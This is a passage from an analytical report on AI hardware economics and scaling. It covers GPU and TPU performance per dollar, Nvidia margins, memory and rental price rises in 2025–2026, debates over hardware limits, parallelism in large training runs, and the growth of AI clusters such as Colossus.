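Google's and Amazon's own chips look like far better value than Nvidia's in Epoch AI's data, which prices TPUs at what Google pays its manufacturing partners and GPUs at what customers pay Nvidia, including Nvidia's profit. On that basis, Google's TPU v6e gave 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as an H100 in late 2025. The figure doesn't apply to companies that rent TPUs from Google, because they don't get them at cost.

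Earlier estimates based on release prices were lower. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) used prices that Epoch AI calculated by dividing the price of an eight-GPU server by eight, so they included the server's other parts. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the release prices of Nvidia's datacenter GPUs doubled about every five years, while 16-bit throughput doubled every 1.43 years. Together, these rates imply that throughput per dollar grew about 41% a year (own arithmetic). They also found that prices rose almost twice as fast for the best GPU of each year, which would lower the growth in throughput per dollar for those chips to roughly 30% a year.

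### How the forecasters' assumptions compare

The table lists the assumptions and measurements from slowest to fastest. The conversions between columns are own arithmetic.

| Estimate | Assumed or measured | Growth per year | Time to double | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lohn and Musser, four-year doubling | Assumed | 19% | 4.0 years | 13.3 years |
| Carey, slow case | Assumed | 21% | 3.6 years | 12 years |
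| Rahman, release prices | Measured | 30% | 2.6 years | 8.8 years |
| Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, FP32 | Measured | 32% | 2.5 years | 8.3 years |
| Lohn and Musser, two-year doubling | Assumed | 41% | 2.0 years | 6.6 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 16-bit | Measured | 41% | 2.0 years | 6.6 years |
| Epoch AI, purchases since 2023 | Measured | 49% | 1.7 years | 5.8 years |
| Carey, fast case | Assumed | 78% | 1.2 years | 4 years |

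Every measured rate falls within Carey's range, and so does Epoch AI's entire 90% interval, a tenfold gain in 4.5 to 7.5 years. His slow case, based on FP32 prices, was too slow.

Lohn and Musser's main assumption, that the price of compute would stay flat, was clearly wrong for buyers. So was the assumption that compute per dollar would double every four years. The actual pace was close to a doubling every two years, which they treated as rapid. The slow-hardware scenario that Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla thought most likely was also too pessimistic.

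### Nvidia's margins and the price of memory

The computing a dollar bought could have grown even faster if Nvidia had not raised its profit margin. Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion* (2026) that the company's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, was 74.8% in the quarter to October 2026. Nvidia therefore sold its products for about four times what they cost to make, on average.

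Nvidia's margin had risen by 15 to 20 percentage points over several years, according to Pan's *AI computing costs keep climbing*, a Chinese article that draws on reporting by The Information. At the old margin and the same production cost, a dollar would have bought 1.6 to 1.8 times as much from Nvidia (own arithmetic). This is only a rough guide for AI chips, because the margin covers everything the company sells.

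In 2026, memory became another reason for higher prices. High-bandwidth memory is a form of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers, and manufacturers make both from the same limited supply of silicon wafers. Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* (2026) cites a JP Morgan estimate that DRAM prices will have risen by 400% between 2024 and the end of 2026. To secure its supply, Nvidia raised its purchase commitments from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, and told investors that this was mainly for several years' worth of memory.

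Server makers have passed the cost on. GPU servers now cost 20–30% more, and some customers' bills have risen by as much as 45% after they signed a contract, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in Tom's Hardware's *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%*. At the rate of improvement Epoch AI measured, a 20–30% rise cancels about five to eight months of progress (own arithmetic).

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a set of charts it updated in November, still gives a growth rate of 49% a year, but that rate is based on purchases that end in 2025, before most of these increases. It also covers only the chip and the module it sits on. Epoch AI's figures imply a price of about $42,000 for a GB300 module (own arithmetic), while Pan reports about $70,000 for each GB300 in a complete rack of 72.

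### Did rents rise, as Lohn and Musser warned?

Lohn and Musser also warned that the price of computing might rise if demand exceeded supply. They noted that a shortage in 2021 had pushed some GPUs to two or three times their retail price. Something similar happened with rented GPUs in 2026.

SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) tracks the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract, using a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers. The price rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, although before late 2025 most people in the market had expected it to drop as Blackwell chips arrived. SemiAnalysis attributes the increase to rapidly growing use of AI, especially coding agents, and to higher server prices that led some operators to delay or abandon new clusters.

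Rents kept rising, and by October they were up 35% since January for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported these figures from Ornn, a trading platform for computing.

Sarı (2026) found in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* that the median advertised rent for the oldest group of GPUs fell from $1.77 to $1.06 an hour between October 2024 and November 2026. The median for the newest group rose from $2.12 to $5.45, partly because the mix of GPUs on offer changed.

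The rent for a GPU can rise without computing costing more than it did in 2021. The table converts several rents into the cost of a petaFLOP/s-day at each chip's 16-bit peak (own arithmetic). The September prices are Ornn's, as reported in *Even Nvidia's older H100 is scarce*, a Korean news article (Jeong, 2026). The prices for Nebius, a company that rents out GPUs, come from Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026), and Amazon's come from IntuitionLabs, a consultancy.

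| GPU | Type of price | Date | Dollars per hour | Dollars per petaFLOP/s-day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | Google, on demand | Late 2021 | 2.48 | 476 |
| A100 | Google, on demand | Late 2021 | 2.94 | 226 |
| H100 | One-year contract | October 2025 | 1.70 | 41 |
| H100 | One-year contract | March 2026 | 2.35 | 57 |
| H100 | Ornn | September 2026 | 3.28 | 80 |
| B200 | Ornn | September 2026 | 6.75 | 72 |
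| H100 | Nebius, on demand | October 2026 | 4.50 | 109 |
| B200 | Nebius, on demand | October 2026 | 8.50 | 91 |
| H100 | Amazon, on demand | October 2026 | 6.88 | 167 |

Lohn and Musser were right that a shortage could push prices up, but the increases only partly reversed the earlier fall. All the 2025 and 2026 prices are still below the A100's price in 2021.

For customers who rent by the hour, though, progress has been slow. A B200 from Nebius in October 2026 provided 2.5 times as much computing per dollar as an A100 from Google almost five years earlier. That is a gain of about 20% a year, nearly the same as Lohn and Musser's four-year doubling. An H100 at Amazon's on-demand price provided only about 1.35 times as much as the A100, or a gain of 6% a year (all our own calculations). Both comparisons are across different companies and end during a shortage, so they probably understate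 the long-run trend.

The gain from new chips also looks smaller when measured by rents than by purchase prices. At Ornn's rental prices, a B200 gave only 11% more 16-bit throughput per dollar than an H100, while at Epoch AI's purchase prices the closely related GB200 gave about 75% more. When new chips are scarce, customers bid up the rent of old ones until the two are almost equally good value. IFP, an American think tank, also considers the best chips of the H100's generation highly competitive with Blackwell on performance per dollar.

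Customers also pay for features other than peak throughput. The H200 computes no faster than the H100, but in September it cost 39% more to rent (own arithmetic), presumably because its memory is larger and faster.

The companies that train the largest models are less exposed to these hourly prices. According to SemiAnalysis, AI labs dominate the market for four- to five-year contracts for clusters of tens of thousands of GPUs. A lab that signed such a contract before the 2026 shortage would have avoided much of the increase, but any lab that needed extra capacity quickly had to pay the new rates.

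## Were the hardware gains one-time steps?

Compute per dollar doubled about every two years, mostly because chips got faster. If the extra speed came from features that designers can add only once, such as tensor cores, progress should slow as those features run out. Two studies of chip physics, from 2019 and 2022, predicted such limits. In December 2025 Tim Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, argued that GPUs had already reached them.

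### The accelerator wall

Engineers turned to specialised chips because transistors were improving more slowly. In *The Accelerator Wall*, Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019) asked how much of these chips' speed came from design and how much still came from better transistors. They divided each chip's measured gain by the gain expected from its physical resources alone, and called the result the chip specialization return.

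The expected gain comes from formulas fitted to the datasheets of 1,612 ordinary processors and 1,001 GPUs. The formulas predict throughput from a chip's manufacturing process, size, clock speed and power limit. Bitcoin-mining chips, for example, became 510 times as fast per unit of area within a few years. Better transistors alone would have made them 307 times as fast, according to the formulas, so design contributed a factor of only 1.7.

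Graphics chips gave a similar result. Frame rates in games rose 13- to 16-fold over several generations of GPU, but design contributed a factor of 1.0 to 1.6. Design contributed more for neural networks, up to sixfold in about four years on FPGAs, which are chips that users can rewire after manufacture. Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected these gains to level off as the field matured. They also found that moving a task to a new kind of chip gave a large boost that did not recur.

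They tied the limit to the 5-nanometre manufacturing process, which the industry's 2017 roadmap projected as the last, and gave no calendar date. On the largest practical chips made that way, they expected graphics performance to rise by another 1.4 to 2.5 times and neural networks on FPGAs by 2.1 to 3.4 times, with any further gains having to come from better design.

Chips have since passed that point. Nvidia's H100 reached the 5-nanometre generation in 2022, and its Rubin chips move to 3 nanometres. Fuchs and Wentzlaff also assumed that a large GPU would draw 345 watts, while the B300 draws about 1,100 watts and contains two dies. Because their GPU data came from games, their numerical limits are weak evidence about GPUs that train neural networks.

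AI chips also had an advantage over most of the chips in the study, because neural networks tolerate rounding and designers could therefore keep using fewer bits for each number. Matrix multiplication is almost as simple as the one fixed function a Bitcoin miner calculates, but the miner's result has to be exact. SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, describes tasks like the miner's as confined, because they leave designers little to improve after the first reasonable design.

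### Limits on transistors and cores

Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu put a date on the limit in Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022). Their model uses data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. They started with 21 features that might predict a GPU's speed and found that transistor size and the number of cores were enough. They then extended the trend in each until it reached a physical limit.

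Hobbhahn and Besiroglu put the absolute minimum transistor size at 0.7 nanometres, roughly the size of a silicon atom, and thought the real limit was probably below 3 nanometres. Once transistors stop shrinking, designers can still fit more cores on a chip by building each core from fewer transistors. The simplest cores in the data used about 600,000 transistors, and the simplest in GPUs for machine learning used about 2.4 million. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's best guess for the minimum number of transistors per core lay between those two figures.

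The forecast comes from 1,000 runs of the model with different limits and trends. In the median results, transistors stop shrinking in about 2030 and GPUs stop getting faster in about 2033. The full forecast was a plateau between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for FP32 on general-purpose cores.

By that measure, the forecast is still unresolved. The B300 reaches 0.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in FP32, just below the bottom of the range. But its tensor cores reach 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in dense 16-bit arithmetic, two and a half times the top of the range. FP32 performance could plateau on schedule and still have little to do with how fast chips train models. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu also noted that they had not allowed for three-dimensional chip designs, and that transistors might shrink more slowly than in the past.

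*Predicting GPU Performance* seems to contain a mistake in its price figure. It puts the final GPUs at 10²² to 10²³ FLOP per dollar over a three-year life. But a GPU running at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs about that many operations in three years, so the paper appears not to have divided by the GPU's price. At $30,000 a GPU, the range would be about 3 × 10¹⁷ to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, and an H100 at that price already reaches the top of it in 16-bit arithmetic (own calculation). In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, its authors said they had wanted to forecast performance per dollar but found prices too hard to estimate.

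Limits on energy efficiency seem further off. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, concluded that training runs beyond 10³⁵ FLOP would probably need a radically different kind of computing. That threshold is 200 million times the compute used to train Grok 4. If training compute kept multiplying by 4 to 5 each year, it would reach the threshold in the late 2030s (own arithmetic), though money or electricity could easily run out first.

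### Dally's thousandfold gain

Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, explained where the company's gains had come from at Hot Chips, a chip-design conference, in August 2023. Dally (2023), in *Hardware for Deep Learning*, compared the K20X of 2012, at 3.94 trillion operations per second, with the H100, at 4,000 trillion. He divided this roughly thousandfold gain into four factors:

- shorter number formats, about 16 times
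- more complex instructions, including those for tensor cores, about 12.5 times
- better manufacturing processes, from 28 nanometres to 5, about 2.5 times
- sparsity, which lets a chip skip some of the zeros in a matrix, about 2 times

These factors multiply to exactly 1,000, but the breakdown is rough. Higher power has no separate factor, for example, although the H100 draws 700 watts and the P100 drew 300. The total is also a gain in peak speed for running models, with 8-bit numbers and sparsity. In dense 16-bit arithmetic, which is closer to what most large training runs have used, the H100 is about 250 times as fast as the K20X was in FP32 (own calculation).

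Shortening numbers from 32 bits to 8 greatly reduced the energy needed to multiply them. In Dally's figures, multiplying two integers takes 3.1 picojoules at 32 bits and 0.2 at 8 bits, about 16 times less. Nvidia has since halved the length again, to 4 bits. Two more halvings would leave a single bit, and even a 2-bit format can represent only four values. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it implausible that such reductions could continue.

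Designers may still improve 4-bit arithmetic. Dally suggested storing the logarithm of each number, which turns multiplication into addition. In his 4-bit example, the worst rounding error is 33% with integers, 13% with floating-point numbers and 9% with logarithms. Adding the products is harder, because the chip has to convert them back from logarithms first. Logarithms could improve accuracy and save energy, but his figures give no reason to expect another factor of 16.

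**Complex instructions.** A GPU uses about 30 picojoules to fetch and decode an instruction and read its inputs. The arithmetic in an ordinary 16-bit multiply-add uses only 1.5 picojoules, so overhead accounts for about 95% of the energy. An 8-bit tensor-core instruction does 160 picojoules of arithmetic for the same overhead, which reduces the share to 16%. Little further gain is possible here, because removing all the remaining overhead would let the chip do at most 1.19 times as much arithmetic for the same energy (own calculation).

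**Manufacturing process** gains are the most repeatable of the four, because chipmakers have kept introducing new processes. They are also slow, since a gain of 2.5 times over ten years is about 10% a year (own arithmetic).

Nvidia's sparsity feature works only when at least two of every four numbers are zero. Dally listed patterns with more zeros as a possible next step. They would help only if models still worked well with that many zeros, and they wouldn't help training with dense matrices.

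Dally's account is nearly the reverse of what Fuchs and Wentzlaff found in graphics. In his account, a gain of about 400 times came from sources other than the manufacturing process. Some of that must come from larger chips and higher power, which Fuchs and Wentzlaff would have counted as physical gains. Even so, specialization improved performance far more for neural networks than it had for games, and most of that improvement came from the two factors that are hardest to repeat.

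### Dettmers and Fu

Dettmers (2025) argued in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* that GPU price-performance peaked around 2018. He attributed later progress to features that designers can add only once: 16-bit arithmetic, tensor cores, HBM, and 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic.

Dettmers researched short number formats, and he says in *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (Dettmers, 2026) that Nvidia's Blackwell chips use his findings. He left that field in August 2024, partly because he thought efficiency research was reaching diminishing returns.

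The dates don't fit his account very well, at least for Nvidia's datacenter GPUs. The P100 had 16-bit arithmetic and HBM in 2016, and the V100 added tensor cores in 2017. Only the 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point formats came after 2018, and neither can explain the 20-fold rise in dense 16-bit throughput from the V100 to the B300.

The claim that price-performance peaked is also wrong for these GPUs in 16-bit arithmetic, though it is nearly true for FP32 on general-purpose cores. Dettmers's argument makes more sense as a forecast, because Dally's figures show that designers have little instruction overhead left to remove and few bits left to cut from number formats.

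Dettmers also sees data movement as a limit. The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026) describes this as the von Neumann bottleneck, meaning that data has to travel between a processor and a separate memory. By Dally's figures, reading a 32-bit number from memory outside the chip takes 640 picojoules, about 170 times the energy needed to multiply two such numbers (own arithmetic). Data movement matters less for training than for running a model for one user.

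Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level GPU software at the AI cloud company Together AI, published a reply the same month. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), Fu accepts that there are real constraints but thinks developers are far from reaching them. He says training runs such as DeepSeek-V3's and Llama 4's often use only about 20% of their chips' peak throughput, and running models often uses less than 10%. He expects better software and 4-bit training to recover much of the rest.

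Software has produced such gains before. Dally reported that over about two and a half years, software made the A100 up to 2.5 times as fast on MLPerf, an industry training benchmark.

But the 20% figure is less encouraging than it seems. If Meta trained Behemoth, its largest Llama 4 model, on H100s, the run reached about 20% of their FP8 peak (own arithmetic). Each chip did about as much work per second as in Meta's earlier BF16 run for Llama 3.1 405B, and utilization halved only because the FP8 peak is twice as high. Some of the unused capacity that Fu points to is therefore a theoretical FP8 speedup that the run did not achieve.

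Recovering it would also be a one-time step. Even going from 20% to 100% would equal only about a year of growth at 4 to 5 times a year (own arithmetic).

Fu's other main point is that existing models were trained on older hardware, and that clusters of more than 100,000 newer GPUs had not yet shown their full effect. That is a good reason to expect more training compute even if chips stop improving, but it doesn't rebut Dettmers's argument about whether the chips themselves will get much better.

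### Where Blackwell's gains came from

The step from Nvidia's H100 to its Blackwell generation is a useful test because the manufacturing process changed so little. Blackwell uses TSMC's 4NP, which Del Sozzo and colleagues list among Nvidia's recent custom processes. That process belongs to the same 5-nanometre family as the H100's, whereas the A100 and H100 had each moved to a new process generation.

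The table shows how dense 16-bit throughput changed at each step (own arithmetic).

| Step | Throughput per GPU | Throughput per die | Throughput per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 to A100, 2017–2020 | 2.5 times | 2.5 times | 1.9 times |
| A100 to H100, 2020–2022 | 3.2 times | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| H100 to B200, 2022–2024 | 2.3 times | 1.1 times | 1.6 times |
| H100 to B300, 2022–2025 | 2.5 times | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |

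With little improvement in the manufacturing process, the gain per die almost disappeared. This fits Fuchs and Wentzlaff's argument that specialised chips still depend heavily on better transistors. But this is only one generation, and Nvidia used some of Blackwell's silicon for 4-bit arithmetic, which a 16-bit comparison doesn't measure.

Nvidia can advertise a much larger gain by comparing Blackwell's FP4 peak with the H100's FP8 peak. That gain divides into three factors (own arithmetic):

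| Source of the gain | H100 to B200 | H100 to B300 |
|---|---|---|
| Two dies instead of one | 2 times | 2 times |
| More 16-bit throughput per die | 1.14 times | 1.26 times |
| FP4 instead of FP8 | 2 times | 3 times |
| Total | 4.5 times | 7.6 times |

The middle row covers all the gains in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic from the manufacturing process, higher clock speeds and better design. In the B300, FP4 contributes a factor of 3 although its numbers are only half as long as FP8 numbers, so Nvidia must have also expanded the 4-bit circuits. SemiAnalysis puts the B300's FP4 throughput more than 50% above the B200's, while its 16-bit throughput is only 11% higher (own arithmetic).

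Power overlaps with all three factors because a second die needs electricity to run. The B300 draws 57% more power than the H100 and does 61% more 16-bit operations per watt, so about half of its 2.5-fold gain in 16-bit throughput came from drawing more power and half from using it more efficiently (own arithmetic).

Nvidia could repeat the second-die step by joining three or four dies, but buyers would have to pay for the extra silicon, memory and electricity. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu left chip size out of their model partly because larger GPUs might improve performance without improving price-performance. Switching to FP4 reduces the silicon needed for each operation, but Nvidia can make that switch only once.

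Unlike Blackwell, Rubin moves to a new manufacturing process, at 3 nanometres, and doesn't add dies to each GPU package. According to SemiAnalysis, the first Rubin racks hold 72 packages, the same number as Blackwell's NVL72. Nvidia's planned name for them, NVL144, appears to count the two dies in each package separately. If the A100 and H100 are a guide, the new process should raise 16-bit throughput per die by much more than Blackwell did. If it doesn't, Dettmers's forecast will look considerably stronger than his account of the years since 2018.

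## How did clusters grow from thousands of chips to hundreds of thousands?

A developer can also enlarge a training run by connecting more chips, if manufacturers make enough of them and the chips don't spend too long waiting for each other. Lohn and Musser expected both conditions to be hard to meet. They calculated that if the old growth trend continued, a single model would need every AI chip in every datacenter by December 2025. They also called the traffic between processors "arguably the main impediment" to larger models, and noted that some experts doubted whether developers could split up models such as GPT-3 much further. Less than three years after they wrote this, one company was running a cluster of 100,000 GPUs.

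### An overestimate of the chip supply

Lohn and Musser estimated accelerator supply from sales data. Manufacturers shipped 123 million GPUs of all kinds in the second quarter of 2021, and Nvidia's share implied that it shipped about 75 million a year. Nvidia earned 37% of its revenue from datacenters, so they assumed that 37% of its GPUs, or 28 million, went to datacenters. Nvidia had about 80% of the datacenter market, so they estimated a total of 35 million accelerators a year from all manufacturers.

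They assumed that an accelerator lasts three years, so about 105 million would be running at once. They also assumed that each ran at 163 TFLOP/s, a speed researchers had measured on A100s. Over three years, these chips together would perform about 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP (own arithmetic), the trend line's value for December 2025.

The weak step is treating 37% of revenue as 37% of chips. A datacenter GPU costs far more than a typical gaming GPU, so that share of revenue represents a much smaller share of chips. Lohn and Musser acknowledged this in a footnote and said their count was probably too high.

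Later sales data confirm that the count of 35 million chips a year was several times too high, even for 2022 to 2025, when production was much larger than in 2021. Epoch AI estimates that companies had bought AI chips equal to 20.2 million H100s by the end of 2025. Its count in January 2026 was just over 15 million, as The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported. Both figures are totals for several years, whereas 35 million a year would have meant 140 million chips from 2022 to 2025 alone. For that many chips to equal 20.2 million H100s, the average chip would have had to be one-seventh as fast as an H100, or less than half as fast as an A100 (own arithmetic).

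This error made the forecast too optimistic. With a tenth as many chips, the old trend would have exhausted the supply about 11 months earlier, around the start of 2025 (own arithmetic). The supply did not run out because training compute had fallen below the old trend. Training Grok 4 took about one three-thousandth of the compute that the trend line reached in December 2025 (own arithmetic).

### Four ways to divide the work

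The claim about traffic depends on how developers spread a model over many chips. Lohn and Musser illustrated this with Megatron-Turing NLG, a 530-billion-parameter language model that Nvidia and Microsoft announced in October 2021.

In data parallelism, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model on a different share of the text. After each step the groups average their gradients, so every copy makes the same update. Megatron-Turing was trained with eight copies. Developers once used this method alone, with a full copy on each chip, but the largest models no longer fit on one chip.

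Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside a layer across GPUs. In Megatron-Turing, eight GPUs in one server each held an eighth of a layer's parameters and had to combine their partial results before the next layer could start.

With pipeline parallelism, different chips hold successive layers of the model, like stations on an assembly line. The text goes through in small portions, so the chips with later layers can work on one portion while the chips with earlier layers start on the next. Each copy of Megatron-Turing was split across 35 servers this way.

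Expert parallelism suits mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses only a few of many subnetworks, called experts. Developers put the experts on different chips and send each token to the chips that hold the experts it uses. The traffic is uneven because some experts receive more tokens than others. DeepSeek limited the traffic in DeepSeek-V3 by letting each token use experts on at most four servers.

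Each copy of Megatron-Turing used 280 GPUs (35 × 8), so eight copies used 2,240. Lohn and Musser put the total at 4,480, twice as many, which is probably the number of GPUs in Nvidia's whole machine.

Meta combined data, tensor and pipeline parallelism to train Llama 3.1 405B. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, it ran 128 copies of the model, each split into 16 pipeline stages of 8 GPUs, for a total of 16,384 GPUs. Lohn and Musser's warning was about model size, and Meta partly avoided that problem by using much of its compute to train on more text rather than to make the model larger. Llama 3.1 405B has fewer parameters than Megatron-Turing, which came out almost three years earlier.

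### What slows a large cluster down

Meta's run shows why developers use each method where they do. Each training step covered about 16.8 million tokens, which would take 16,384 GPUs about 6.3 seconds at 400 TFLOP/s each. Every GPU held about 3.2 billion parameters, so at two bytes per gradient it had 6.3 GB to average with the GPUs holding the same parameters in other copies of the model. The usual way of averaging sends about twice that amount, which would take a quarter of a second over Meta's network at 50 GB/s per GPU (all own arithmetic).

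Tensor parallelism needs much more bandwidth. The eight GPUs that share a layer exchange partial results about four times for every sequence of 8,192 tokens. Each GPU in Meta's run would have sent roughly 240 GB per step this way, which would take almost five seconds over the network (own arithmetic). Nvidia's direct links between GPUs in the same server are nine times as fast, so the same transfer would take about half a second. Developers therefore usually keep tensor parallelism inside a server, or inside a rack if fast links connect the whole rack. Nvidia's Blackwell racks extend those links from 8 GPUs to 72.

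A pipeline loses time when it fills and empties, because the last stage has nothing to do until the first portion arrives. If p is the number of stages, m is the number of portions, and each GPU's layers form v separate pieces that the portions visit in turn, then

**idle share = (p − 1) ÷ (vm + p − 1)**

Each copy of the model in Meta's run was split into 16 stages and received 16 sequences per step. The GPUs would have been idle 48% of the time if each had kept its layers in one piece. Splitting each GPU's layers into eight pieces reduces the idle time to about 10%.

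Before Meta doubled the number of GPUs, each copy of the model received 32 sequences, and the idle share with eight pieces would have been about 6%. That difference alone would lower utilization from 43% to 41%, which matches the fall Meta measured (own arithmetic). The match depends on assuming eight pieces, but it shows how adding copies can waste time even on a fast network.

Meta could have avoided this loss by giving the extra copies more text, but that would have meant a larger batch, the amount of text in each step. A larger batch gives a more accurate average of the gradients, but beyond some size the improvement is small and the extra text does little to speed up learning. At Meta's batch size of 2,048 sequences, at most 2,048 copies could have work. At 128 GPUs per copy, that is about 262,000 GPUs, which would be idle about 65% of the time with one sequence per copy (own arithmetic).

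Latency, the delay before even a very short message arrives, is another limit. Each training step must pass through the layers in order, forwards and then backwards, and the next step can't begin until the previous one finishes. Adding chips can shorten the calculations but not the delays between them.

Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph estimated these limits in *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024), using a theoretical model in which a training run lasts at most three months. In that model, moving data starts to reduce utilization significantly above about 10²⁸ FLOP, and runs above about 10³¹ FLOP are impossible even at low utilization. They found that much larger runs might be feasible if developers could increase batch sizes more aggressively or build models with fewer, wider layers.

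Training Grok 4 took a twentieth of 10²⁸ FLOP. At growth of 4 to 5 times a year, the largest runs would reach 10²⁸ FLOP around mid-2027. A three-month run of that size would need about 3.2 million H100s at 40% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic (own arithmetic). Lohn and Musser were therefore right that traffic between processors would limit training, but they expected it much too early. Their figure of 163 TFLOP/s, 52% of the chip's peak, came from a test on 3,072 A100s. Meta still got 41% of peak with more than five times as many GPUs.

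Failures become more frequent as a cluster grows. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same failure rate per GPU, a run on 100,000 GPUs would stop every half hour, and one on 200,000 every quarter of an hour (own arithmetic). A single fault can stop the whole run because the copies of the model have to finish each step together.

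After a fault, the software restarts from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the run. If each restart took ten minutes, Meta would have lost about 5% of its time, but a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would lose a third (own arithmetic). Meta kept its run going more than 90% of the time. Much larger clusters need to recover faster, or let the other groups of chips continue when one fails.

### From V100 systems to Colossus

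In January 2019, Summit, a scientific machine at the US Oak Ridge National Laboratory, had the most chips of any leading AI supercomputer, with 27,648 V100s. Few other systems had more than 10,000 chips. In May 2020, Microsoft announced a system with 10,000 GPUs that it had built for OpenAI. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on part of a Microsoft cluster.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which has since become part of SpaceX, started its Colossus cluster in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024. It had 100,000 H100s by September and 200,000 chips by February 2025, probably 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s. SemiAnalysis, in a passage that OODA Loop's *xAI’s Colossus 2* reproduces, says that xAI built the original cluster in 122 days.

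For *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues collected data on more than 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025, then fitted trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest in 16-bit arithmetic when they began operating. Their performance grew 2.5-fold a year (90% interval 2.4 to 2.7), doubling every nine months. The number of chips per system and the speed of each chip both grew about 1.6-fold a year.

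Comparing only Summit and Colossus gives slower growth. Colossus had 7.2 times as many chips as Summit, an increase of about 38% a year, and 57 times the performance, an increase of about 93% a year (own arithmetic). A footnote in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* implies only about a sixfold performance gain, but it seems to overstate Summit's performance tenfold. Summit was far ahead of most systems of its time, as were several other large systems from 2017 and 2018. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that including pre-2019 systems would probably lower the growth rate for chip numbers.

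Those early machines mostly served scientific research, so the faster rate is probably a better guide to AI companies. The leading company-owned systems grew 2.7-fold a year, and those in the public sector 1.9-fold. But the data cover only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity and about half of the systems used for the 25 largest training runs.

Training runs whose details are public have all used far fewer chips. Rahman (2024), in *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*, compares the 800 GPUs that Google used for one model in 2016 with the 16,384 that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. The number grew by about 46% a year (own arithmetic). Google trained Gemini Ultra on even more chips but did not publish the exact number.

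### Chips and H100-equivalents

Clusters now contain such different chips that a simple count can mislead. Epoch AI adds up the peak 8-bit throughput of all the chips at a site and divides by the H100's 1,979 TFLOP/s. The result, in H100-equivalents, can be higher or lower than the number of chips.

The table uses Epoch AI's estimates for sites where it also gives a chip count. The details come from its pages *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* and *Colossus 2*. The last column is this report's own calculation, as is the total of 440,000 chips, which is the sum of three groups in SpaceX's stock-market filing.

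| Site | Date | Physical chips | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | September 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 100,000 | 1.0 |
| Colossus 1 | February 2025 | 200,000 H100s and H200s | 200,000 | 1.0 |
| Abilene, first building | September 2025 | 50,000 GB200s | 127,000 | 2.5 |
| New Carlisle | October 2025 | Nearly 500,000 Trainium2s | 300,000 | 0.6 |
| Colossus 2, first phase | October 2025 | 110,000 GB200s | 278,000 | 2.5 |
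| Colossus 2 | June 2026 | 440,000 GB200s and GB300s | 1,112,000 | 2.5 |

Amazon's New Carlisle cluster, in Indiana, uses the company's own Trainium2 chips. In October 2025 it had more chips than Colossus 2 would have the following June, but about a quarter of the throughput. From the 200,000-chip Colossus 1 to Colossus 2, the chip count rose 2.2-fold and throughput rose 5.6-fold (own arithmetic).

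The choice of 8-bit arithmetic makes little difference here. In 16-bit arithmetic, Colossus 2 had about 5.4 times the peak throughput that Colossus 1 had sixteen months earlier, while the trend that Pilz and colleagues found would have given only about 3.4 times as much (own arithmetic).

Epoch AI found that the record size for a single site doubled every seven months between August 2024 and May 2026, or grew 3.3-fold a year. The rate is uncertain because so few sites have held the record. When Epoch AI randomly varied the sizes and dates within its margins of error, most results fell between 2.3- and 5.1-fold a year.

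Two of the records have since disappeared. Epoch AI had put Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio at about 760,000 H100-equivalents in late May 2026, but its *Meta Prometheus* now gives 419,000 for that month. The trend still holds because Colossus 2 reached 1.1 million soon afterwards. By late November 2026, Epoch AI listed Colossus 2 at 1,475,000, followed by OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, at 1,019,000 and New Carlisle at 818,000. The record has doubled about every six and a half months since August 2024, when it was 80,000 (own arithmetic).

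Power has grown more slowly than computing capacity because newer chips do more work per watt. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the highest power at any single site doubles every ten months.

### Which planned dates the builders met

In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast when five sites would reach one gigawatt of total power, including cooling. Epoch AI's later site pages give only IT power, the capacity available to the computing equipment. To make the figures comparable, the table multiplies IT power by Epoch AI's usual allowance for cooling and other overhead, which is 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* explains these ratios. The figures in the last column are this report's own calculations, except for Abilene, where Epoch AI gives 1.2 GW for the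 finished site.

| Site | Forecast date for 1 GW | Outcome on later estimates |
|---|---|---|
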